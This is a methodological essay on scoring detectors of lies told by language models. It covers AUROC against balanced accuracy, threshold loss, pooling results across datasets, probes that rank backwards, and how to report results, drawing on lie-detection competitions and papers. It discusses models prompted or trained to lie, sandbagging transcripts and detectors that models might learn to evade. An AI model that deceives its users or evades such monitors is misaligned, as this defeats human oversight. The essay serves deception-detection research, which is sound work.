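A balanced accuracy above the AUROC is a reason to look at the ROC curve. If the curve's slope never increases from left to right, as when the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spreads, the curve lies on or above the two straight lines joining any of its points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those lines is the balanced accuracy at that point, so the AUROC must be at least as large. The judge baseline was an exception on Notus with Gemma, where its AUROC was 0.530 and its balanced accuracy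 was 0.552. A gap that small could easily be chance, but a large one would suggest that some lies score unusually low, as in the example with 40% and 60% of the lies.

### A minimum for the threshold loss

Researchers often publish AUROC and balanced accuracy without the underlying scores, so readers can't search for the best threshold. But the AUROC alone is enough to calculate a minimum for the balanced accuracy at that threshold.

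Let J be the largest difference between TPR and FPR at any threshold on the test data. No point on the ROC curve can then be higher than FPR + J, or higher than 1. The curve must stay under a line that starts at height J on the left edge, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The space above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − J, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)²/2.

Rearranging gives

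J ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)),

best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2).

Subtracting the submitted balanced accuracy from this minimum gives the smallest possible threshold loss. The calculation assumes only that the scores and decisions come from the same rows. It works for any score distributions and any prevalence of lies, with or without tied scores.

In the running example, the formula gives a minimum of 0.80, and the best threshold reaches 0.841. The minimum is exact when each class's scores are spread evenly over a range and the two ranges have the same width. When each class's scores have a single central peak, the best threshold usually does better than the minimum.

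In the next table, we apply the formula to the organisers' baselines on Iris, leaving out those with an AUROC near or below 0.5. EleutherAI published the AUROCs and balanced accuracies, and we calculated the last two columns.

| Baseline | Suspect model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Best threshold, at least | Threshold loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up probe | Qwen | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.926 | 0.108 |
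| Mean probe | Qwen | 0.950 | 0.635 | 0.842 | 0.207 |
| Did-you-lie probe | Qwen | 0.854 | 0.500 | 0.730 | 0.230 |
| Mean probe | Gemma | 0.812 | 0.560 | 0.693 | 0.133 |
| Unrelated-questions probe | Gemma | 0.786 | 0.502 | 0.673 | 0.171 |
| Follow-up probe | Gemma | 0.753 | 0.505 | 0.649 | 0.144 |
| Judge | Nemotron | 0.970 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.045 |
| Judge | Qwen | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.866 | 0.038 |
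| Judge | Gemma | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.840 | 0.038 |

The mean probe on Qwen fell 0.365 short of a perfect balanced accuracy. At least 0.207 of that, and probably more, came from the threshold, and at most 0.158 came from the ranking. If the two classes' scores followed normal curves with equal spreads, the best threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.88 for the mean probe, 0.95 for the follow-up probe and 0.77 for the did-you-lie probe. Finding those thresholds would have required the Iris labels.

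The probes' thresholds were probably too high. If Iris is split evenly, a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 means a probe flagged as many honest replies as lies, and the simplest explanation is that it flagged nothing. The follow-up probe's 0.505 on Gemma means it flagged only two more lies than honest replies. Liars' Bench sets its probes' thresholds to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, and the organisers, three of whom co-wrote it, may have used the same rule.

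A strict false positive budget alone would not explain results this low. If the scores for each class were normally distributed with equal variance, a true FPR of 1% would have given a balanced accuracy of 0.905 for the follow-up probe on Qwen, 0.745 for the mean probe and 0.596 for the did-you-lie probe. All three did worse, so their scores may also have shifted between the calibration data and Iris.

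Al Zami and colleagues report an even larger loss. Their layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the Liars' Bench threshold. Its balanced accuracy was therefore at most 0.5, although another threshold would have given at least 0.821. When they set thresholds on each dataset's own honest answers instead of on ordinary instructions, balanced accuracy changed by at most a few hundredths. This suggests that the 1% budget was too strict for good balanced accuracy, whichever honest answers they used to set the threshold.

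Strong entries can have threshold losses too. On Notus with Nemotron, EleutherAI's black-box entry had an AUROC of 0.923 and a balanced accuracy of 0.762, at least 0.04 below what it could have scored with the best threshold. For EleutherAI's white-box entry on Iris with Qwen, the formula puts the best possible balanced accuracy at 0.937 or higher, but the entry scored 0.965. The formula therefore can't show whether this entry had a threshold loss, which could be anywhere from zero to 0.03.

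### Medians on models trained to lie

The drop in balanced accuracy that Cooney and colleagues found on models trained to lie could have come from worse scores, badly placed thresholds or both. Their AUROCs help distinguish these causes. The table gives medians, with the figures for prompted lies by the same base models in brackets.

| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.85) |
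| Did-you-lie probe | 0.75 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.81) |
| Output-probability classifier | 0.62 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.85) |

AUROC fell for all three detectors, so their scores became worse at separating lies from honest replies. Changing the threshold would not restore the old performance. The two probes have the same median AUROC, but their median balanced accuracies differ by 0.13, so the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work probably lost more balanced accuracy because of its threshold.

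The formula for the minimum applies to a single detector's results but not to a pair of medians, because the model with the median AUROC need not be the one with the median balanced accuracy. If each median covers the 13 trained models individually, we can still draw a weaker conclusion. At least seven models then had an AUROC of about 0.75 or more with the first probe in the table, so each could have reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 at some threshold. At least seven had a balanced accuracy of about 0.52 or less. With only 13 models, at least one must be in both groups and have a threshold loss of roughly 0.12 or more. The typical loss could still be much smaller.

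Cooney and colleagues also report results for a single model, which avoid this problem. They prompted Qwen 3.5 27B to believe the user was a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so a better threshold would have raised balanced accuracy by at least 0.10. The did-you-lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which leaves much less to gain from a better threshold.

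The later *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a new probe on the seven trained models built from Qwen 3.6 27B and reports a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe. The new probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and it reads the denial itself instead of using a follow-up question. The 0.75 also covers models built from Qwen 3.5, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the scores, and not only the thresholds, could be much better.

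### Ranking by AUROC in Aletheia's Quest

Organisers who rank entries by a single number have to decide whether setting the threshold is part of the task. The Aletheia's Quest leaderboard switched from balanced accuracy to AUROC after three weeks, matching the rule Cadenza Labs had already published for the final ranking. Neither the competition page nor EleutherAI's account explains why the leaderboard switched or why AUROC was preferred for the final. The page says only that ranking across all the held-out datasets means a detector should generalise.

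The metric can change which detector scores higher. On Iris with Qwen, the follow-up probe had a higher AUROC than EleutherAI's black-box entry (0.989 vs. 0.967) but a much lower balanced accuracy (0.818 vs. 0.905). The metric also affects how hard a test looks. EleutherAI considered Iris practically solved by the judge baseline, whose mean AUROC there was 0.961, but acknowledged that the baseline's balanced accuracy was only 0.821.

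The best argument for AUROC is that a threshold is much easier to replace than a ranking. A few dozen labelled transcripts from the new setting may be enough to choose a threshold that works for the follow-up probe, but changing the threshold can't fix a detector that ranks at random. An organiser looking for promising methods would not want to discard the follow-up probe because its threshold was badly chosen.

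Other papers give related reasons for using AUROC. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a competition to detect whether code files had been in a model's training data. The organisers also ranked entries on held-out data, and chose AUROC because researchers in that field do not agree on an acceptable FPR. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC to test whether a model's activations separate lies from true statements at all. It acknowledges that deployed detectors need strict limits on false positives, but leaves those limits to future work.

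But when organisers calculate AUROC within each dataset, it doesn't measure whether a single threshold would work on all of them, and every user has to choose a threshold. An entrant could add 5 to all the scores on one dataset, so that no single threshold worked everywhere, and still keep the same rank. This leaves entrants with no incentive to make their scores comparable between settings, which is hard and would be very useful. Ranking by balanced accuracy at the submitted threshold provides that incentive, since it tests the complete detector that someone would run.

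When the test data are undisclosed, balanced accuracy may rank one entrant above another because of how their scores on the hidden data happened to shift relative to their thresholds. An entrant can also gain from a batch rule, such as flagging the top-scoring half of the transcripts, unless the organisers send transcripts one at a time.

### Accuracy at a fixed cut-off in SVC 2025

Accuracy is a riskier choice. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to detect human deception from video and audio. Entrants submitted scores between 0 and 1, and the organisers applied a threshold of 0.5 and ranked entrants by accuracy. Entrants can still choose their own threshold under this rule, because one who prefers 0.6 can subtract 0.1 from every score.

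The three training datasets were split almost exactly evenly between truth and deception. The first-stage test came from a television game show and had 862 deceptive statements and 187 truthful ones. A detector that called every statement deceptive would have been right 82.2% of the time. The detector in the running example would have been right 84.1% of the time at its threshold of 1.0. Lowering the threshold to 0.24 would raise its accuracy to 89.6% but reduce its balanced accuracy from 0.841 to 0.777. An entrant who learned the class balance could therefore rank higher without improving the detector.

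The final results came from a different set. The winner had an accuracy of 62.4% and an F1 of 43.9%, while the runner-up had 60.4% and 57.0%. Lin and colleagues published these figures to six decimals, which is enough to recover the counts behind them. The figures fit a test of 599 items, of which the winner got 374 right and the runner-up 362. The F1 values imply that the winner got 88 items right in the class that F1 treats as positive and 286 in the other, and that the runner-up got 157 and 205.

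Lin and colleagues do not give the class sizes for this test, but the counts imply that the runner-up had the higher balanced accuracy if the positive class had 275 items or fewer. With 200 positives, for example, the runner-up would have had 0.649 and the winner 0.578. With 300, the winner would have been ahead, at 0.625 to 0.604. Ranking by accuracy may therefore have put the weaker detector first.

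Accuracy is easy to understand, and it is a reasonable choice when the test data have the same class balance as actual use and false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. Both conditions are hard to justify for lie detection.

### Actual and minimum cost in speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated speaker recognition since 1996, and its design avoids having to choose between the ranking and the threshold. Systems compare recordings and decide whether the same person is speaking. NIST fixes the cost of each mistake and an assumed prevalence π in advance, and then calculates

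cost = cost of a miss × π × (1 − TPR) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − π) × FPR.

It reports two versions of this cost. The actual cost uses the system's decisions, and the minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the same recordings. If both kinds of mistake have a cost of 1 and π is 0.5, the cost is 1 minus balanced accuracy, and the actual cost minus the minimum cost is the threshold loss.

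The design also works when positives are rare. In the running example with both costs at 1 and a prevalence of 1%, the best threshold is 3.30. The cost there is 0.95, on a scale where flagging nothing has a cost of 1. If all the test scores are 1 higher, the actual cost at 3.30 rises to 1.68, but the minimum is still 0.95. Readers can see from the minimum that the scores are as useful as before, and from the actual cost that the system at this threshold is worse than no system.

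The organisers must agree on the costs and the prevalence, which is harder for lie detection than for a bank that checks callers' voices. The minimum cost is also slightly optimistic because it uses the test labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which studies a detector of alignment failures, uses a fairer comparison. It reports AUROC, F1 at a threshold of 0.5, and F1 at a threshold chosen on one half of the items and applied to the other. Items built from the same source stay in the same half, so near-copies cannot inflate the result.

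Aletheia's Quest collected both a score and a decision for every transcript, so its organisers could report results the way NIST does without rerunning any detector. They could still award the prizes by AUROC. Publishing the balanced accuracy of each entry's submitted decisions, and the balanced accuracy its scores would give at the best threshold, alongside AUROC would show which entries are ready to use and which need a new threshold.

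### True positive rate at a low false positive rate

Someone who monitors a model for rare lies can only use thresholds with very few false alarms, and most of the area under the ROC curve is outside that range, so a natural measure is the TPR at an FPR of 1%. Al Zami and colleagues report it for several detectors on Llama, setting the threshold for each dataset on that dataset's honest answers. The knowledge direction in the table comes from comparing questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can.

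| Detector | Mean AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and knowledge directions combined | 0.906 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Persona direction | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.778 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The knowledge direction has a higher AUROC than the ordinary probe, but the ordinary probe catches about 10 percentage points more lies at both low FPRs. The combined detector and the persona direction have practically the same AUROC, but the persona direction catches noticeably more lies at an FPR of 1%. An organiser who wants a monitor would therefore choose differently from one ranking by AUROC.

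These thresholds come from the test labels. To test whether a threshold also holds on new data, an organiser would have to apply each entrant's submitted threshold and report both TPR and FPR, since a high TPR means little if the FPR is 8%.

The hidden datasets in Aletheia's Quest were too small for either version of TPR at 1% FPR. They had between 48 and 200 honest replies each, so a 1% limit would have allowed at most two false positives, and none in the smallest dataset, where the highest-scoring honest reply alone would have set the threshold. In the running example, with 48 honest replies, the measured TPR could plausibly be anything from 0.10 to 0.71, depending on which honest replies the test included. An organiser who wants to rank by TPR at 1% FPR needs at least several hundred honest replies in every dataset, or a looser limit such as 10%.

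## Combining and reporting results from several datasets

The baseline judge in Aletheia's Quest was excellent on one validation set and close to useless on the other. EleutherAI's figures give it an average AUROC of 0.961 on Iris and 0.556 on Notus. Each average covers three suspect models, and the individual results were all 0.949 or higher on Iris and 0.611 or lower on Notus. The mean over the two sets is 0.758, which suggests a mediocre detector, although the judge never performed at that level on either set.

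Differences between means can mislead in the same way. EleutherAI's final black-box entry beat the judge by 0.168 in mean AUROC, but the gain was 0.005 on Iris and 0.329 on Notus. Its balanced accuracy was higher than the judge's by 0.080 on Iris and 0.222 on Notus. The entry ranked Iris transcripts hardly better than the judge did, so most of its gain in balanced accuracy there probably came from a better threshold.

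### Detectors that rank backwards

A mean AUROC near 0.5 can come from a detector that performs at chance on every dataset, or from one that ranks examples well on some datasets and in reverse on others. With Gemma as the suspect model, the organisers' did-you-lie probe scored 0.338 on Iris and 0.705 on Notus, for a mean of 0.52. Averaging over the models instead gives 0.561 on Iris and 0.569 on Notus, so the reversal is visible only in the AUROC for each model on each dataset.

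During the competition, EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes, mostly by subtracting the average activations for honest replies from those for lies. Probes that looked promising on the development data often fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. The team later ran five of the probes on its gauntlet, and each worked very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one.

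A significant reversal on at least one dataset is weak evidence when many datasets are tested. A useless probe tested on 28 datasets at the usual 5% level has about a 51% chance of showing at least one by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the reversals in all five probes, but researchers should still report the number and size of the reversals.

A 2026 replication of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method found reversals far too large to be due to chance. It used a separate probe for each combination of five open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and three deception datasets. Mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset a probe was trained on. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

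Of the 30 results, 19 were at or above 0.5, so the median was too, although that mean suggests that the probes were guessing. Five results pulled the mean down. They came from probes trained on role-plays and tested on transcripts of deliberate underperformance, where AUROC ranged from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 results averaged 0.52. Reversing the sign of the five probes would have given AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.84, but knowing to do so would have required labels from the new dataset. The cause may be formatting, since the role-plays were free text and the underperformance tests were multiple choice. The small models also read only replies written by a 70-billion-parameter model, so the results may not apply to models that write their own lies.

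To deal with reversals, EleutherAI let the single linear probe in its final white-box entry affect the score only when the transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

### Pooled and per-dataset AUROC

Cadenza Labs ranked entries by the average of their per-dataset scores. A pooled AUROC would also compare lies from one dataset with honest replies from another. The share of these mixed pairs grows with the number of datasets, reaching 90% for ten datasets of the same size and with the same share of lies.

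Pooling datasets can make a useless detector look good. Suppose datasets H and L are the same size, but 90% of the replies in H are lies, compared with 10% in L. The detector can't tell lies from honest replies in either dataset, so its AUROC is 0.50 in each. Its scores are normally distributed within each dataset with a standard deviation of 1, but their mean is 2 higher in H, perhaps because the transcripts there are longer.

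Pooling can also make a good detector look mediocre. Suppose half the examples in each of H and L are lies, and the scores in each dataset follow the two curves of the running example, so AUROC is 0.92 within each, but the scores in H are shifted up by 4 relative to those in L. The table breaks down the pairs in both cases.

| Lie from | Honest reply from | Useless detector: share of pairs | Lie scores higher | Good detector: share of pairs | Lie scores higher |
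|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 9% | 0.500 | 25% | 0.921 |
| H | L | 81% | 0.921 | 25% | 1.000 |
| L | H | 1% | 0.079 | 25% | 0.079 |
| L | L | 9% | 0.500 | 25% | 0.921 |

Multiplying each share by the probability beside it and adding up gives the pooled AUROC:

useless detector: 0.09 × 0.500 + 0.81 × 0.921 + 0.01 × 0.079 + 0.09 × 0.500 = 0.84

good detector: 0.25 × (0.921 + 1.000 + 0.079 + 0.921) = 0.73

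The pooled metric ranks the useless detector highest. Pooled balanced accuracy has the same problem. With a threshold halfway between the two datasets' scores, the useless detector gets 0.77 on the pooled items but 0.50 on each dataset separately.

The one argument for pooling is that a pooled AUROC can reveal when no single threshold works on both datasets, which per-dataset AUROCs can't. The good detector has this defect. A threshold of 1.0 gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on L and 0.50 on H. But reporting balanced accuracy on each dataset at one shared threshold also reveals the defect, without rewarding a detector for recognising which dataset a transcript came from.

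Some researchers pool only pairs of a lie and an honest reply from the same dataset. This avoids comparing replies from different datasets, but it weights each dataset by its number of lies times its number of honest replies. A dataset with 200 of each has 40,000 pairs, while the hidden dataset whose 172 rows include 26 lies has 3,796. The first would count more than ten times as much, although it has only 2.3 times as many rows.

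### Datasets with only one class

AUROC is undefined on a dataset that contains only lies or only honest replies, because it compares lies with honest replies. Datasets with only one class are common, and made up 11 of the 17 in Fomin's study of malicious prompts. The builder can report the FPR on a dataset of honest replies and the TPR on a dataset of lies.

Some programs calculate balanced accuracy over whichever classes are present, so on an honest-only dataset they return the true negative rate, even though balanced accuracy is undefined there. A detector that flags nothing then scores 1.0, which raises its average. Replacing a missing AUROC with 0.5 pulls a good detector's mean towards chance. It is safer to leave the dataset out of both averages and report its true negative rate separately.

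If many datasets contain only one class, the builder can average the TPR over all datasets with lies and the FPR over all datasets with honest replies, then combine the two averages into a balanced accuracy. This uses all the data, but the builder should still report the range behind each average. For example, the mean FPR on Fomin's five benign datasets was 6.5%, far below the rate on Enron.

Joining a dataset of lies to a dataset of honest replies can give a high AUROC even if the detector can't recognise lies. A detector that merely scores the lies dataset 2 points higher would get 0.92. Anyone who has no alternative to combining datasets this way should choose the honest dataset before scoring and repeat the calculation with several others. If the AUROC varies widely between honest datasets, the detector is probably responding partly to the source.

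### Mean, median, minimum and other summaries

The next table summarises six detectors from Aletheia's Quest. Each has six AUROCs, one for each combination of validation set and model family.

| Detector | Mean | Median | Minimum | Results above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.945 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 6 of 6 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.926 | 0.940 | 0.859 | 6 of 6 |
| Judge | 0.758 | 0.780 | 0.526 | 3 of 6 |
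| Mean probe | 0.644 | 0.583 | 0.464 | 2 of 6 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.632 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 1 of 6 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.565 | 0.501 | 0.338 | 1 of 6 |

The mean is a sensible headline figure because it estimates the result on a new dataset drawn at random from the same population. But it hides failures, and the median hides them even more. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 on six datasets and 0.30 on the other four has a median of 0.95 and a mean of 0.69. The judge's median of 0.780 falls in the wide gap between its results on Iris and its results on Notus, so it doesn't represent the judge's performance on either.

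The minimum across datasets exposes reversals, but it tends to fall as more datasets are tested, even if the detector is equally good on all of them. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 0.92 on every dataset, and each dataset has 110 lies and 110 honest replies, roughly the average size in the gauntlet. By chance alone, its lowest measured AUROC would be about 0.894 across ten datasets and about 0.885 across 28. A minimum is therefore useful only with the dataset's name, class counts and interval, so that readers can judge whether the detector failed or the dataset was small.

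The share of results above a floor is easy to understand, and a user who needs a detector to work in most settings may care about it more than the mean. The researcher has to choose the floor in advance, because the best detector with a floor of 0.8 may not be the best with a floor of 0.9. With a floor of 0.8, results of 0.79 and 0.30 count the same, so the share can't replace the minimum.

A size-weighted mean weights each dataset by its number of items. It has the smallest sampling error when the detector performs equally well on every dataset. Performance usually differs between datasets, and the mean then mainly reflects performance on the largest one.

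When the test data are undisclosed, the mean and minimum across datasets are good figures to report in an abstract, but they don't replace a table with every result.

### The number of datasets limits what can be claimed

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on eight datasets and 0.55 on two, and each dataset has 200 lies and 200 honest replies. The mean AUROC is 0.87. Sampling error within the datasets gives this mean a standard error of about 0.005, so a 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 0.88. That interval applies to new transcripts from the same ten datasets and provides very little information about how the detector would perform on an eleventh.

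A bootstrap over datasets gives an interval for datasets of the same kind:

1. Draw ten datasets at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average their AUROCs.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

Each draw has a 20% chance of picking one of the two bad datasets, and each bad dataset drawn lowers the average by 0.04. The middle 95% of the resamples contain zero to five bad datasets, so the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.95 and is about ten times as wide as the first interval.

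More transcripts would hardly narrow it. The variance of the mean over K datasets is approximately

(variance of the true AUROC between datasets + average sampling variance within a dataset) / K.

In this example, the first term is about 100 times the second. Labelling four times as many transcripts in each dataset would halve the first interval but barely change the second. Collecting 40 datasets instead of ten would roughly halve the second interval.

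The bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few datasets. With only Iris and Notus, the judge's resampled mean can take just three values: 0.556, 0.758 and 0.961. The textbook interval based on Student's t distribution is 0.758 ± 2.57, which covers every possible AUROC, so two datasets are enough to show that a detector's performance varies but not to predict how it will do on a third.

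When several models share a dataset, each resampling draw should take the whole dataset with all its models. Resampling the individual results would treat them as independent and make the interval much too narrow. The judge has six results from only two datasets, and the replication on small models has 30 from only three. The same applies to datasets from one source. Nine teams built the ten hidden datasets in Aletheia's Quest, so at least one team supplied more than one. If a team's datasets share scenarios, it is safer to resample teams.

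To compare two detectors, the researcher can subtract one's result from the other's on each dataset and resample the differences. This removes the variation caused by some datasets being harder for both detectors. EleutherAI's white-box entry beat its black-box entry by 0.021 on Iris and 0.018 on Notus. Two similar gains are better evidence than a large gain and a loss with the same average, though two datasets are still very few.

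Someone who deploys a detector may care less about the mean than about the risk of a failure. If none of K datasets has an AUROC below the chosen floor, the share of similar datasets that would fall below it could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/K)

at 95% confidence. This is 26% for ten datasets and 10% for 28. Getting it down to 5% takes 59 datasets.

All these calculations assume that the datasets are a random sample from the settings of interest. Teams in Aletheia's Quest built their datasets to defeat existing detectors, so an interval computed from those datasets applies to other datasets built with the same aim. It may understate the detector's performance on ordinary chat and overstate its performance on a model that has learned to evade it.

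### Six datasets of high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, that might lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from artificial conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. GPT-4o supplied the labels. The mean AUROC was 0.916.

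| Dataset | Test items | Used in development | Reviewers agreeing with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF (chats with harmful requests) | 2,984 | Yes | 89% |
| Aya Redteaming (harmful prompts) | 1,513 | No | 75% |
| ToolACE (conversations with tool use) | 734 | Yes | 87% |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 604 | Yes | 93% |
| Mental Health (social media posts) | 540 | No | 92% |
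| MTS Dialog (doctors and patients) | 86 | Yes | 84% |

A size-weighted mean would give HH-RLHF 46% of the weight and MTS Dialog 1%. The equal-weighted mean gives them the same weight, although MTS Dialog's AUROC would have a standard error of around 0.03. Equal weights are still the better choice if each dataset represents a different kind of use, but they make the mean depend heavily on MTS Dialog's 86 conversations.

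McKenzie and colleagues give the probes' AUROC as 0.95 on HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, but show the other four results, which must average about 0.91, only as bars in a chart. On Mental Health, the probes did worse than almost all the language models used for comparison, and often raised false alarms on very short posts, such as a question about a schedule. A table with all six values would show how far the Mental Health result fell below the mean. It would also help with a discrepancy in the mean AUROC of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which the paper gives as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another. The difference between those two figures is three times the gap between the probes' mean and the lower one.

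The two datasets kept out of development are the best guide to performance on undisclosed test data, because the team used development portions of the other four while choosing its methods, such as the type of probe. An average over all six mixes familiar sources with new ones. Separate means for the two groups would be more informative, even though one would rest on only two datasets.

The study's error bars show only how much the results changed when the team trained each probe three times with different random seeds. They do not cover variation from the choice of test items, datasets or training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) suggests how large the variation from training data can be. For each of six test sets, Claude Opus 5 wrote five prompts for generating training data. On one test set, the resulting probes differed by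 0.23 in AUROC. Across new samples from the same prompt, the standard deviation of AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.016.

Labels can limit the score on each dataset as well. If a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of A gets a measured AUROC of

½ + (1 − 2ε)(A − ½).

If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect detector gets an AUROC of only 0.80. On Aya Redteaming, reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time. If every disagreement were a random labelling error, the highest possible AUROC would be about 0.75, or 0.88 at the top of the reviewers' confidence interval. The probe got 0.90. Either many of the disagreements were the reviewers' mistakes, which is plausible because they agreed with each other on only 58% of these items, or the probe had learned to predict which items GPT-4o would label high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues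 acknowledge the second possibility.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty* also reports a label audit in which a language model rejected about a fifth of the contested ToolACE labels. The paper treats label quality as the likely limit on performance on that dataset, so a low AUROC there may reflect the labels more than the probe.

The hardest dataset can change with the metric. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on the same six collections using log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false positive rates and is not comparable with ordinary AUROC. On Llama 3.1, the best result was 98.4% on MTS Dialog but 28.5% on Aya Redteaming. Four types of probe each came first on at least one dataset. A user who needed a low false positive rate on prompts like Aya's would learn little from the average of the six.

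### A results table and the facts beside it

A results table should have a row for every dataset, with both balanced accuracy and AUROC in each row. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives a good reason to include both. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Earlier work had reported that they were near chance on tasks such as detecting sycophancy. The paper attributes this largely to the threshold, because oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" to everything, even though the difference between their scores for "Yes" and "No" carried a strong signal. Readers need AUROC to see that such a detector is usable, and accuracy to see that its answers are useless as given.

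The example below shows invented results for a lie detector with a threshold of 1.0. The brackets give 95% intervals for new transcripts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Lies | Honest | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 200 | 200 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.84 (0.80–0.88) | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) |
| Secret keeping | 100 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 (0.69–0.79) | 0.92 (0.88–0.96) |
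| Party game | 60 | 140 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.57 (0.51–0.64) | 0.64 (0.56–0.72) |
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 500 | – | 0.02 (0.01–0.04) | – | – |
| Mean of the first three | | | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The rows lead to different decisions. On secret keeping, the detector ranks well but flags half the honest replies, so a new threshold would help. On the party game, the ranking is weak. Neither problem shows in the means, which also have no interval for new datasets because three datasets are too few to give a useful one.

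Readers need some facts that don't fit into the table. For the invented detector, they might look like this:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Labels | The model contradicted an answer that it had given consistently without pressure to lie. Two people read 50 transcripts from each dataset and rejected 4% of the labels. |
| Source of the threshold | The value that maximised average balanced accuracy on 12 development datasets. |
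| Date fixed | 3 March. The organisers held a hash of the complete detector and scored the test on 20 March. |
| Use of the test data | None. The detector scored each transcript alone and used one threshold throughout. |
| Averages | Equal weight for each dataset with both classes. Ordinary chat has no lies, so neither mean includes it. |
| Worst dataset | Party game, with an AUROC of 0.64. |

The two dates show that the builder fixed the threshold before the test.

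Lie-detection researchers have begun to agree on what such reports should contain. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, held in San Francisco in February 2026. The participants voted on 15 principles for evaluating methods that detect deception and judged five essential: establishing the ground truth, documenting key assumptions, testing transfer to other distributions, specifying what the method should detect, and specifying the inputs used to test it.

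The two tables above cover most of this. The rows show transfer, and the entry on labels gives the ground truth and defines a lie. The builder would still have to add the assumptions, such as access to the model's activations, and say whether the models lied because of a prompt or their training.

None of the five essential principles concerns the threshold. The closest of the 15 principles was to document the intended balance between false positives and false negatives. Seven participants considered it essential, five thought it would be nice to have, and two chose neither. One participant suggested requiring it for deployed methods but not for research papers. That is reasonable for a paper that reports only AUROC, but a paper that reports balanced accuracy should state the balance, because a result of 0.68 could mean a weak detector or, as in the running example, a good one with a 1% false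 positive budget.

Ten participants considered documenting known failures nice to have, and only six considered it essential. They were partly worried that not every team has time to search for failures deliberately. Naming the worst dataset among those already tested requires no further testing, so there is little reason to make it optional. One group proposed that anyone who trains a detector should study at least two distributions. Two would be enough to reveal a gap like the judge's between Iris and Notus, but estimating how often such gaps occur requires many more.
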